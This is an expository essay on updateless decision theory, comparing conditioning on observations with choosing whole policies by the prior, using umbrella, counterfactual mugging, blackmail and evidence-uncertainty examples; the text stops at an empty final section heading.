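# Observation and conditioning in updateless decision theory

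## What does it mean to update on an observation, and what does it mean not to?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it is uncertain about its situation. Agents usually learn something before they choose. On the standard account, the agent then updates by discarding every possibility that the observation rules out, and picks the best act for those that remain. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, keeps the discarded possibilities in the calculation. The agent responds to what it sees as it would have wanted to before knowing what it would see. The two approaches give the same advice in most everyday choices, but they can differ when something elsewhere depends on how the agent would respond to what it sees.

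### The terms

One small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A traveller is leaving home and has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

A *world* is one complete way things could turn out in the problem, including the agent's own choice. Rain with the umbrella in hand is one of the four worlds in the example. An *event* is a set of worlds, so "it rains" is the set of the two rainy ones. A *partition* divides the worlds into events so that each world is in exactly one, as "rain" and "sun" do here. An agent typically learns from an observation which part of some partition it is in.

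The *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to worlds before it observes anything. Suppose the traveller gives rain 30 percent and sun 70 percent, whatever he carries. *Utility* is a number for how good a world is by the agent's own standards. The traveller assigns 10 to a sunny day without the umbrella, 8 to any day with it, and 0 to a soaking. *Expected utility* is the average utility, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so a traveller who cannot see the sky should take it.

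*Conditioning* on an event means setting the probability of every world outside the event to zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A traveller who assigns rain a probability of 0.3, then sees rain and conditions on it, raises that probability to 1. An *action* is what the agent does on one occasion (taking the umbrella), while a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make (take it if it rains, leave it if the sun is out). With two actions and two possible observations, the traveller has four possible policies.

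### The two procedures

Suppose the agent observes an event E. An *updateful* agent conditions on E and then looks for the best action:

choose the action a that maximises Σ Pₐ(w | E) · U(w), summing over the worlds w in E.

An *updateless* agent ranks whole policies by the prior, and only then consults its observation:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ P_π(w) · U(w), summing over all worlds w; then do π(E).

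U(w) is the utility of world w. Pₐ(w | E) is the probability of w after conditioning on E, supposing the agent takes action a, and P_π(w) is the prior probability of w supposing the agent follows policy π.

Both procedures lead the traveller to act in the same way. Taking the umbrella only in rain has a prior expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4, against 8 for always taking it, 7 for never taking it and 5.6 for taking it only in sunshine, so the updateless traveller takes it only in rain. The updateful traveller takes the umbrella when he sees rain, because 8 is more than 0, and leaves it when he sees sun, because 10 is more than 8.

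The second formula ranges over policies instead of actions and drops the conditioning. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the first change achieves little without the second. In the example, once the traveller has deleted the sunny worlds, the part of his policy that deals with sunshine makes no difference, and the best policy prescribes the same action for rain that conditioning would have recommended.

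MacDermott and colleagues also separate the question of updating from an older dispute in decision theory, about whether an agent should consider only what its action would cause or also what the action would be evidence for. They distinguish three positions in that dispute, each with an updateful and an updateless version, for six theories in all. The dispute affects how one specifies Pₐ and P_π, but one can study the difference between the two formulas without settling it.

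### Where the updateless procedure came from

The idea began with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that is very good at predicting what agents do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The agent knows all this and learns that the coin landed heads.

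An updateful agent refuses to pay because it has conditioned on heads, and in every world it still considers possible, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if Omega predicts perfectly. The explainer *Updateless Decision Theory* classifies this as dynamic inconsistency, because an agent following either of the two most common decision theories refuses when Omega asks, although the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing if consulted beforehand.

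*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent card game without Omega. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, because Bob's p falls to zero. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, he infers from her silence that the card is high, and she loses a full dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To get that better average, she has to hide a low card even though, considering only that card, she would rather show it.

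Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post does not yet use the name "updateless". Dai pictures the agent as a program whose input is everything it remembers and perceives. The program works out what would follow from returning each possible output on that input, across all the worlds it cares about, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never conditions on the input. It may leave a world out of the comparison if it never receives that input there and nothing there depends on its output in some other way, but this only saves work, because such a world contributes the same amount to every option. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world stays in the comparison because, although the agent is never asked for money there, Omega's prediction depends on what it would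 do if asked.

This first version selected one output for the input the agent received. In February 2010 Dai revised it to select the entire mapping from inputs to outputs, because he had found a case where the two methods give different results. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes both versions. The updateless formula given above corresponds to the revised one.

### The case for choosing policies

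Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the revised method *policy selection* and trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing among global policies. Their main argument for it is that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it conditioned on its observations, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always behave as if it selected policies.

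The first half follows almost immediately. Conditioning assigns an action to each possible observation, and that assignment is a policy. This policy is one of the candidates, so the best candidate must score at least as high under the prior.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to illustrate what it means not to update. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. After releasing it, the researcher would give the agent a day to stop the damage by paying $100 million, but will release it only if quite sure of being paid. An agent that conditions on the release would pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is instead to refuse, the researcher doesn't release it. An agent that conditions on the release can't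 arrive at this policy, because it considers only worlds where the virus is already out.

The argument is sound, but "best" here means best by the prior, and a defender of conditioning will question that standard. An agent that pays Omega after seeing heads is $100 poorer than one that refuses, and it knew this when it paid. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory along related lines. They argued that if a rule brings disaster only to agents who cannot bind themselves in advance, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham examines that defence and suggests rejecting it. The mathematics does not settle which standard is right, but it does show that the choice matters only where the two procedures recommend different acts.

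### What an updateless agent does with what it sees

An updateless agent does not ignore its observations, though the name can suggest that it does. Some early explanations could give the same impression. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, says of counterfactual mugging that updating on the coin "doesn't affect anything, because the theory is 'updateless'". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agent acts the same way whatever it sees.

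An updateless agent does not ignore its observation. The last step in the second formula is to do π(E), and the agent cannot do that without knowing E. But it does not treat the other worlds as though they had never been possible. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 post on the theory, puts it this way: "Observations are for locating yourself". The agent uses what it sees to work out where it is in a plan that also covers other situations.

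An example in Dai's original post quantifies the difference. Someone draws balls one by one from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent does no explicit updating. It looks for the function from past draws to predictions with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9. A Bayesian who conditioned on each draw would give the same predictions. This policy scores about −7.98 in total whatever the order of the balls, while an agent that ignored the draws and said one half every time would score −10. An updateless agent uses the draws because the policy of doing so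 scores higher.

### Observing as becoming a part of oneself

A third way to describe observation is similar to the updateless one. It treats the traveller as a team of two *subagents*, where a subagent is a part of an agent that controls some of its choices and treats the rest as part of the environment. One subagent decides what to do in rain, and the other decides what to do in sunshine. Observing rain means becoming the rainy-day subagent, whose choices take effect only in the worlds where it rains. This idea is part of the theory of Cartesian frames. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the theory represents a situation as a table in which the agent's choice and the environment's choice together determine the resulting world.

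The rainy-day subagent keeps every world in its calculation. If its partner leaves the umbrella at home when the sun shines, the sunny worlds add 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the overall expected utility, whatever the rainy-day subagent does. Taking the umbrella in rain adds 2.4, and leaving it adds nothing. The updateful traveller, who drops the sunny worlds from the calculation, compares 8 with 0 instead. Both prefer to take the umbrella. The 2.4 is 8 multiplied by the prior probability of rain, and multiplying every option's utility by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank.

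All of this depends on the rainy-day choice having no effect in the sunny worlds, which is why they drop out of the comparison. If it did have an effect there, the updateful traveller would ignore it, because he gives those worlds probability zero. Even a small effect can change which choice is best. In counterfactual mugging, Omega need not predict well for paying to have the higher prior expected utility. It is enough that being the sort of agent that pays raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, since one percent of $10,000 is the $100 at stake. What should an agent do when its response takes effect almost only in the worlds where it makes the observation, or when it cannot tell exactly what it has observed, as when the traveller hears something on the roof that is probably rain?

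## When do conditioning and choosing a policy give the same answer?

Three assumptions and a few lines of algebra show that the updateful and the updateless agent always act the same way. Cases that fall slightly short of this are easier to judge by comparing them with the exact case.

Suppose the traveller now owns a heavier umbrella. A dry walk with free hands scores 0, carrying the umbrella scores 7 in any weather, and getting soaked scores 10, where higher scores are worse. The probability of rain is still 0.3, and he can see from the window whether it is raining.

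| Policy | Score in rain | Score in sun | Prior expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry only in rain | −7 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Never carry | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Always carry | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Carry only in sun | −10 | −7 | −7.9 |

The updateless traveller adopts the policy with the highest expected utility. The updateful traveller carries the umbrella when he sees rain, because −7 is better than −10, and leaves it at home when he sees sun, because 0 is better than −7. These are the same actions the updateless traveller's policy prescribes.

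The last column shows that carrying the umbrella in rain, rather than leaving it at home, raises the prior score by 0.9 whatever he does in sunshine. The score rises from −3 to −2.1 if he leaves the umbrella at home in sunshine, and from −7.9 to −7 if he carries it. He can therefore decide what to do in rain without first deciding what to do in sunshine.

### The proof

Take a partition of the worlds into cells E₁, …, Eₙ, such as rain and sun. The proof needs three assumptions:

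- (a) The agent can tell which cell it is in.
- (b) The policy does not change the probability of any cell.
- (c) The expected payoff in a cell depends only on the action that the policy assigns to that cell.

Begin with the prior value of a policy π, which is the quantity the updateless agent maximises:

V(π) = Σ P_π(w) · U(w), summing over all worlds w.

Each world lies in exactly one cell, so the agent can add up the worlds cell by cell. Within each cell, it can split the probability of a world into the probability of the cell and the probability of the world given the cell:

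V(π) = Σᵢ P_π(Eᵢ) · [ Σ P_π(w | Eᵢ) · U(w), summing over the worlds w in Eᵢ ].

This only rewrites the total, so it holds for any policy in any problem. A cell of probability zero adds nothing to the total, so we leave it out for now. The bracket is the expected payoff in cell Eᵢ.

Under assumption (b), the policy does not affect how likely the cells are, so P_π(Eᵢ) is the same for every policy and we can write it as pᵢ. The policy can still affect which world within a cell comes about.

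Assumption (c) simplifies the bracket. If aᵢ is the action that π assigns to Eᵢ, the bracket depends on aᵢ and on nothing else in the policy, so one can write it as uᵢ(aᵢ). The value of the policy is now

V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(aᵢ).

Each action appears in one term only. By assumption (a), the agent can also choose the actions independently of one another. An agent that could not tell rain from sun would have to do the same thing in both, and one choice would then appear in two terms. Since it can tell them apart, it gets the largest total by making every term as large as possible:

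max V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ · max uᵢ(a), taking each maximum over the actions a.

After conditioning on Eᵢ, the updateful agent chooses an action that maximises uᵢ(a). The updateless agent maximises pᵢ · uᵢ(a), which ranks the actions in the same order when pᵢ > 0. A policy therefore maximises expected utility under the prior exactly when, in every cell of positive probability, it prescribes an action the updateful agent could choose. If two actions tie for best, the agents may pick different ones, but their expected utility is the same.

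The proof works on either side of the dispute over causes and evidence, as long as both agents take the same side.

An observation is *exact* if assumptions (b) and (c) both hold. Under (b), the agent's choice cannot change whether the event holds. The blackmail case violates this because a policy of refusing keeps the researcher from releasing the virus. Under (c), how the agent would respond if the event holds changes nothing that matters if it doesn't. Counterfactual mugging violates this because Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

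### Observations with a prior probability of zero

Suppose the traveller gave hail a prior probability of zero and then looks out and sees hail. The proof doesn't help him choose a response, because the term for hail in a policy's expected utility is multiplied by zero, so all responses to hail tie. Conditioning doesn't help either, because it would require dividing by zero.

A natural repair is to ask what he would do if he had given hail a tiny probability, and then to let that probability shrink to zero. But the answer can depend on how he divides the tiny probability among the worlds where it hails, and the original prior doesn't settle that, so he needs further beliefs. Economists have developed theories of such beliefs. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) study an agent that moves to the nearest belief compatible with what it has seen, by its own measure of distance. They relate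 this to conditional probability systems, which specify beliefs for every event the agent might observe, including events it had given zero probability.

A similar problem arises for agents that condition on their own actions. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description assigns probability zero to every action the agent will not take. An agent that uses this description therefore cannot compare its options by conditioning on each of them.

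An event can also have probability zero because of the agent's own policy. For example, the virus may never be released, but only because the agent would refuse blackmail. In that case (b) fails, and calling the release a probability-zero event would hide the fact that it is likely under another policy.

### Why looking helps

If the traveller had to choose before looking outside, he would leave the umbrella at home and expect −3. If he looks first, he expects −2.1, so looking is worth 0.9 to him.

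The general reason is an inequality about averages:

max Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ · max uᵢ(a).

The left side is the maximum of an average, because the agent chooses one action for all cells. The right side is an average of maxima, because the agent chooses after learning the cell. No action can score more in a cell than the best action for that cell, so the right side is never smaller. The two sides are equal if the same action is best in every cell that has positive probability. If carrying the umbrella cost 11 instead of 7, the traveller would leave it at home in any weather, so looking out of the window would be worth nothing.

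An agent can also get the larger number by choosing its actions before the observation. It writes a lookup table with an action for each cell and follows it later. This table is a policy, and the best policy achieves the average of the maxima because each entry can be the best action for its cell. This equality depends on the probabilities pᵢ staying the same whichever table the agent writes. If they vary with the table, the best table can do better than one filled in cell by cell, as the policy of refusing blackmail does.

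I. J. Good used the inequality in 1967 to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers to ignore free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Good's conclusion has exceptions, even though the inequality always holds. Schwarz gives several cases in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* where an agent should decline free information. In one, adapted from Bradley and Steele, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first finds out who the villain is, she will enjoy the novel less and choose the biography. Finding out changes the payoffs, so the two sides of the inequality no longer describe the same decision.

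In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take without any evidence about their contents, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90 percent confident that the note is right. If the agent ignores the offer, it can expect to get the dollar. If it reads the note and considers only what its actions would cause, it takes the box the note names and expects 90 cents. The uninformed choice does better because the psychologist placed the money to match it, an advantage that the proof leaves out.

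I think these cases don't change the arithmetic, but they limit what one can infer from it. Observing helps when it changes only what the agent can base its choice on.

### Conditioning as the best plan made in advance

Philosophers have also used nearly the same proof to explain why anyone should condition at all. The usual source is Brown (1976), *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*. An agent knows it will learn which cell of a partition is true and then choose the action that looks best by its new probabilities. Before learning anything, it must choose a rule for updating its probabilities. Judged by the prior, no rule does better than conditioning, whatever decision comes later, and every other rule does worse for some decision.

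*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof line by line. Conditioning leads to the best action within each cell. Multiplying by the cell's prior probability doesn't change which action is best there, and adding up the cells gives the result. In the terms used here, an updating rule combined with a later decision produces a policy, and conditioning produces the best one. The available actions can differ between cells, and Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives each cell its own set.

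An example from *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) shows how updating by a rule other than conditioning can cost money. A meteorologist knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She gives 60 percent to Panama City and 20 percent to Pensacola, both in Florida, and divides the other 20 percent between two towns elsewhere. She is about to ask a friend whether it hit Florida. If the answer is yes, conditioning would take her to 75 percent for Panama City and 25 percent for Pensacola, but suppose she plans to move to 70 and 30. Suppose also that someone will then offer her a ticket for 72 cents that pays a dollar if the storm hit Panama City. Under her plan, she will turn it down. By her prior, buying the ticket after a yes is worth 0.8 × 3 cents, or 2.4 cents, so she expects her plan to leave her with that much less than conditioning would.

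She could also leave the plan open, allowing herself either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20. Pettigrew points out that the standard arguments cover only plans with exactly one response to each piece of evidence. If an open plan scores the average of the responses it allows, conditioning still does at least as well, because an average cannot exceed the best score that any response could achieve. The argument fails for some open plans if she is more likely to settle on 80 percent when the storm did hit Panama City and may treat her own response as further evidence, but in that case she has learned more than her friend's answer.

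Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, score an agent's probabilities by their accuracy as beliefs about the actual world, rather than by practical success. They prove that conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises the expected score. The result requires a score under which an agent always expects its own probabilities to do better than any others. The logarithmic score in Dai's urn example has this property, which is why the best policy there gave the same predictions as conditioning.

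Some scoring rules reward an agent for misstating its probabilities. Suppose an agent's score is the probability it gave to the colour drawn. After one red ball, the chance of another is 4/9. The agent would score about 0.51 on average if it stated 4/9, but about 0.56 if it stated zero.

These arguments justify conditioning by the updateless agent's standard, since they rank plans by the prior and count every world. Conditioning comes out best because of how the problem is set up. The notation already assumes (b), that the prior probability of a world doesn't vary with the updating rule, and (c), that the utility in a world depends only on the action the agent takes there. Counterfactual mugging violates (c), so someone who wants to condition and refuse to pay needs a reason other than Brown's argument.

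Pettigrew notes that an argument about which plan is best supports conclusions about actual behaviour only with further premises, one of which is that a rational agent follows through on its plan. An updateless agent satisfies this premise by definition.

Economists discuss this question in terms of two properties, *dynamic consistency* and *consequentialism*. Dynamic consistency means that after updating, an agent still prefers the choices it planned beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff call it "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". Consequentialism, as Galanis defines it, means that preferences after an observation do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. An expected-utility agent that conditions has both properties in the standard setting. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating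 together from a set of axioms. In counterfactual mugging, an agent cannot satisfy both properties, because paying violates consequentialism and refusing violates dynamic consistency.

The remaining assumption, (a), appears in the philosophical arguments as a condition on evidence. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that this is equivalent to the agent being certain that each proposition it might learn is true if and only if the agent learns it. Reading a digital scale or checking a bank balance comes close enough to meeting this condition. Turning on the radio may not, because a listener who might learn that it is raining in Singapore could also hear only static while it rains there. Zendejas Medina (2023),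 in *Just as Planned*, says that Greaves and Wallace's argument appears to put a surprising limit on rational uncertainty, since an agent could never be unsure what its evidence is. A traveller who has only heard something on the roof is unsure what his evidence is, though the traveller at his window may be sure.

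## Does an unreliable reading by itself separate the two views?

Instruments make mistakes, so an agent that relies on one rarely learns for certain the fact it cares about. This uncertainty alone does not make updateful and updateless agents act differently. A faulty sensor gives the traveller only approximate information about the weather, but he can see exactly what its display shows and condition on that.

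### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the traveller has no window. The payoffs are the same as before (0 for a dry walk with free hands, −7 for carrying the umbrella, −10 for getting soaked), and rain still has probability 0.3. A sensor by the door displays either "rain" or "dry". It displays "rain" with probability 0.9 when it is raining and 0.2 when it is not.

| Policy | Prior expected score |
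|---|---|
| Never carry | −3 |
| Carry only if the display is "rain" | −3.17 |
| Carry only if the display is "dry" | −6.83 |
| Always carry | −7 |

The updateless traveller never carries the umbrella. The updateful traveller works out how likely rain is after each display. A correct "rain" display has a probability of 0.27 and a false alarm has a probability of 0.14, so after "rain" the probability of rain is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. Carrying the umbrella would score −7 and leaving it at home about −6.6, so he leaves it. After "dry" the probability of rain is only about 0.05, so he leaves it again and ends up following the best policy.

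The agreement proof covers this case because the two displays form a partition, and the traveller can tell them apart. His choice doesn't affect what the sensor displays, and his response to one display doesn't affect the outcome under the other.

He goes wrong only if he treats a display of "rain" as proof of rain. He then carries the umbrella whenever the sensor displays "rain", and his expected value is −3.17, which is worse than the −3 he could get without a sensor. His mistake is to condition on rain, which he has not observed, instead of on the display.

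Noise makes the sensor less valuable. This one is worth nothing to him, since he should leave the umbrella at home whatever it displays. If the false alarm rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1, a display of "rain" would raise the probability of rain to about 0.79, and he would carry the umbrella when he saw it. He would expect −2.68 overall, so the sensor would be worth 0.32. A perfect sensor would be worth 0.9, the same as looking out of the window. The updateful and updateless travellers agree on all these values.

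### Experiences with no reading

Sometimes there is no display. The traveller hears something on the roof and becomes more confident that it is raining, but he cannot say what it was about the sound that convinced him. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. Suppose an experience changes the probabilities of the cells E₁, …, Eₙ of a partition to q₁, …, qₙ. The new probability of any event X is then

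P_new(X) = Σᵢ qᵢ · P(X | Eᵢ).

For example, the traveller may think the road floods with probability 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the sound moves his probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6, his probability of a flood rises from 0.22 to 0.34. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the new probabilities is 1.

The rule assumes a condition known as *rigidity*:

P_new(X | Eᵢ) = P(X | Eᵢ), for every event X and every cell Eᵢ with a positive new probability.

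Under rigidity, the sound in the example may change how likely rain is, but not how likely a flood is if it rains. A loud drumming would violate rigidity, because it suggests heavy rain, which makes a flood more likely. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues for a non-rigid update when learning that something is true also changes our views about how it is true. The traveller may be able to restore rigidity by using a finer partition, such as heavy rain, light rain and no rain.

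Under Jeffrey's rule, the updateful traveller leaves the umbrella at home when his probability of rain is 60 percent, because carrying it is worthwhile only above 70 percent. The updateless traveller, however, can't include a response to "that sound" in his policy unless he can say in advance which sound he means.

He could describe the experience by its effect on his beliefs, for example as an event that has probability 0.7 if it is raining and 0.2 if it isn't. Conditioning on that event would raise his probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.21/0.35 = 0.6, and so would conditioning on any other event that is 3.5 times as likely if it is raining as if it isn't. With finitely many worlds, one can always invent an event after the fact that yields the new probabilities, as long as they don't give positive probability to anything the prior had ruled out.

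A policy has to cover all the changes of belief the traveller might undergo, so inventing one event is not enough. Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that conditioning can represent a shift from a prior to a set of possible later beliefs if and only if the prior and the later beliefs satisfy a general form of the *reflection principle*. Roughly, this principle requires an agent's present beliefs to match what it expects to believe later. If the traveller expects to end up at either 0.6 or 0.1, he can treat these as two observations by giving the first a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is his prior. If he expected to end up above 0.3 whatever happened, no choice of probabilities would give 0.3.

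When the numbers do fit, he can plan one action for ending up with a probability of 0.6 for rain and another for ending up with 0.1. The two procedures then agree again, provided he trusts his own reactions, meaning that his prior probability for rain, given that he ends up at 0.6, is also 0.6. If he can't describe the experience even by its effect, the updateless procedure doesn't select an act. The procedure is then incomplete, but it doesn't conflict with conditioning over which act is best.

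### Not knowing what one has learned

In other cases a proposition describes what the agent has learned, but the agent cannot tell which proposition it is. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked dial has a pointer that is equally likely to be at any of twelve positions. When the pointer is at position i, an agent who glances at it learns only that it is at i−1, i or i+1.

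Suppose the pointer is at 5, so the agent learns "4, 5 or 6". If it conditions on this, it gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. But the agent learns exactly this only when the pointer is at 5, so if it conditions on *having learned* "4, 5 or 6", it becomes certain that the pointer is at 5.

Schoenfield proves that conditioning on having learned something maximises expected accuracy in general. The propositions an agent might learn can overlap, as "4, 5 or 6" and "5, 6 or 7" do. But only one of them can be the whole of what it learns, so the statements "I learned the first", "I learned the second" and so on always form a partition. Greaves and Wallace's theorem then applies to these statements, and it follows that an agent should always be certain of what it has learned. Schoenfield thinks people who reject this conclusion would do best to deny that the rational rule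 is the one with the highest expected accuracy.

Conditioning only on the content of what one learns can give the wrong probability, as a game with three cups shows. Bonnie hides a ball under one of the cups, and an agent guesses cup 2. Bonnie then lifts an empty cup, either 1 or 3, choosing by coin toss if both are empty. Conditioning on "the ball is not under cup 1" raises the agent's probability for cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does conditioning on "the ball is not under cup 3". The agent therefore knows in advance that its confidence in cup 2 will rise whichever cup Bonnie lifts.

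Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, uses an argument from Bernhard Salow to explain how an agent could exploit this to fool itself. Someone who wants to believe he is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if he is, and under another cup if he isn't. The friend then reveals an empty cup other than cup 2. After one round, his confidence that he is popular rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and after three more it reaches 8/9, whether or not he is popular. Salow concludes that an agent's evidence must always reveal what that evidence is. Gallow allows that it might not, and instead rejects conditioning on content.

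The same mistake costs money. Suppose that after Bonnie lifts a cup, someone offers the agent a 45-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is under cup 2. An agent that has raised its probability for cup 2 to 1/2 buys the ticket. Under the prior, the ticket is worth about 33 cents, so this policy loses about 12 cents on average. An agent that conditions on *Bonnie having shown it cup 1* stays at 1/3 and declines, which is the best policy.

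In *The coherence argument against conditionalization* (1998), Hild re-examines arguments that derive updating rules from the threat of sure betting losses. According to Gallow, Hild uses such an argument to support the same rule as Schoenfield. Gallow objects that Hild and Schoenfield both assume the agent will carry out its plan without error.

### Plans that an agent may fail to carry out

This assumption matters a great deal in the dial example, because an agent that could respond to exactly what it had learned would always know where the pointer was, even though it can only see the pointer's location to within one position.

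Isaacs and Russell therefore distinguish following a rule from planning to follow it. In their model, an agent that plans to follow a rule guesses where the pointer is and adopts the beliefs the rule assigns to that position. The guess is equally likely to be the true position or either of its neighbours. One can compare rules by their Brier scores. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the truth (1 for the pointer's actual position and 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

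| Rule | Average error if followed perfectly | Average error if the agent only plans to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on having learned the three positions | 0 | 1.33 |
| Condition on the three positions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Keep the prior | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An agent that plans to condition on having learned the three positions is certain of the wrong position two times out of three, and would do better not to look. If it plans to condition on the three positions themselves, a wrong guess does no harm, because the three positions around the guess always include the true one. Isaacs and Russell prove that this second plan has the best expected accuracy on the dial, so they defend conditioning on content in the kind of case where Schoenfield's theorem counts against it.

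Schoenfield had considered a similar objection from Aaron Bronfman, who suggested comparing only rules that the agent can competently carry out. She asks whether this means the agent's actual abilities or the abilities it believes it has. Suppose a mother reasonably but wrongly believes that nothing could stop her from thinking her child is the best player on the team. A test based on believed abilities would require her to be certain that the child is best, even after she has seen and understood evidence that the child is mediocre. Schoenfield also says that her theorem, like Greaves and Wallace's, concerns an ideal processor of information, which can work out that it learned P as easily as it can work out anything else that follows from learning P.

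I think each side is right about the question it asks. An agent that can respond to exactly what it has learned should use Schoenfield's rule, and one that can't should include its own errors when it compares plans. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, calls it unrealistic to assume that an agent is certain to update on a proposition when it is true and certain not to when it is false.

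Conditioning on content does not always make the best plan for an agent that makes mistakes. In another example from Isaacs and Russell, someone is waiting in a café, and the next person to enter is equally likely to be an old friend or a similar-looking stranger. He always recognises the friend, but he mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time. When he thinks he sees his friend, he is right two thirds of the time, so his best plan is to give the friend a probability of 2/3 on those occasions and to be certain it is a stranger otherwise. He can't keep to a plan of being certain when he sees the friend and staying at one half when he sees the stranger, because half the time a stranger would also make him certain.

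Suppose someone offers him a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the person is his friend. The plan to be certain leads him to buy it on three quarters of all occasions, with an expected loss of 10 cents overall. If his probability that it is his friend is instead 2/3, he declines. Conditioning on "I have guessed that it is my friend" would take him from 1/2 to 2/3, but conditioning on a proposition about who came in would not. Isaacs and Russell warn against reading too much into this, since the guess in their model may be only a device for calculation and not something the agent could have an opinion about.

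Gallow reaches similar results with an imagined room that has a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen displays a number from 1 to 4, and the agent tries to press the matching button. Each button sets the agent's probabilities to values the agent chose in advance. The agent's hand shakes, so it presses the matching button 80 percent of the time and each neighbouring button 10 percent of the time, and the agent doesn't notice when it slips. If all four numbers are equally likely, button 2 should give the number 2 a probability of 80 percent, and 1 and 3 a probability of 10 percent each. If the hand never slipped, button 2 should make the agent certain of 2, as Hild and Schoenfield recommend.

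Gallow's rule sometimes gives the same result as Jeffrey's, and it can explain where Jeffrey's new probabilities come from. Someone looks in dim light at a cloth that is equally likely to be blue, violet or green. The cloth looks blue to him 70 percent of the time if it is blue, 20 percent if it is violet and 10 percent if it is green. When it looks blue, he should therefore give blue, violet and green probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. He can include this response in a policy, even if he could not describe what he sees, because he has listed in advance the ways he might react.

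Gallow has no advice for an agent that might end up with beliefs it didn't plan to have in any circumstances. Isaacs and Russell give an example of such an agent. A man's brother is in a music competition, and winning it would give the brother a 90 percent chance of a place at Juilliard. The man can only assign a probability of 0, one half or 1 to his brother getting a place. If his brother wins, whether the man should aim for certainty or one half depends on how error is scored. Certainty does better on the Brier score, with an expected error of 0.1 against 0.25. A logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty for being certain of something false, so one half does better on it. If the man only had to decide whether to buy a particular ticket, he could compare the payoffs without choosing between the scores.

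*Accurate Updating* presents the tension between Schoenfield's result and ordinary conditioning as an apparent dilemma for anyone who thinks we don't always know what our evidence is. Meehan and Zhang defend conditioning by adding up a rule's expected accuracy across different learning situations instead of judging it in one. Among rules that satisfy a condition they call global evidential constancy, they find that conditioning has the highest total, even when some of the situations involve agents who can't tell what their evidence is. This is a reason to condition if one needs a single rule for every situation, but an agent that knows it is playing Bonnie's game can still do better there by taking into account how she chooses the cup.

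In this sense of "approximate", conditioning on the content of one's evidence can lead to a different choice from the best policy. But the disagreement is about which event to condition on and which plans the agent can carry out. In these examples, the agents' choices don't affect worlds in which they would have learned something else.

### The calculator puzzle

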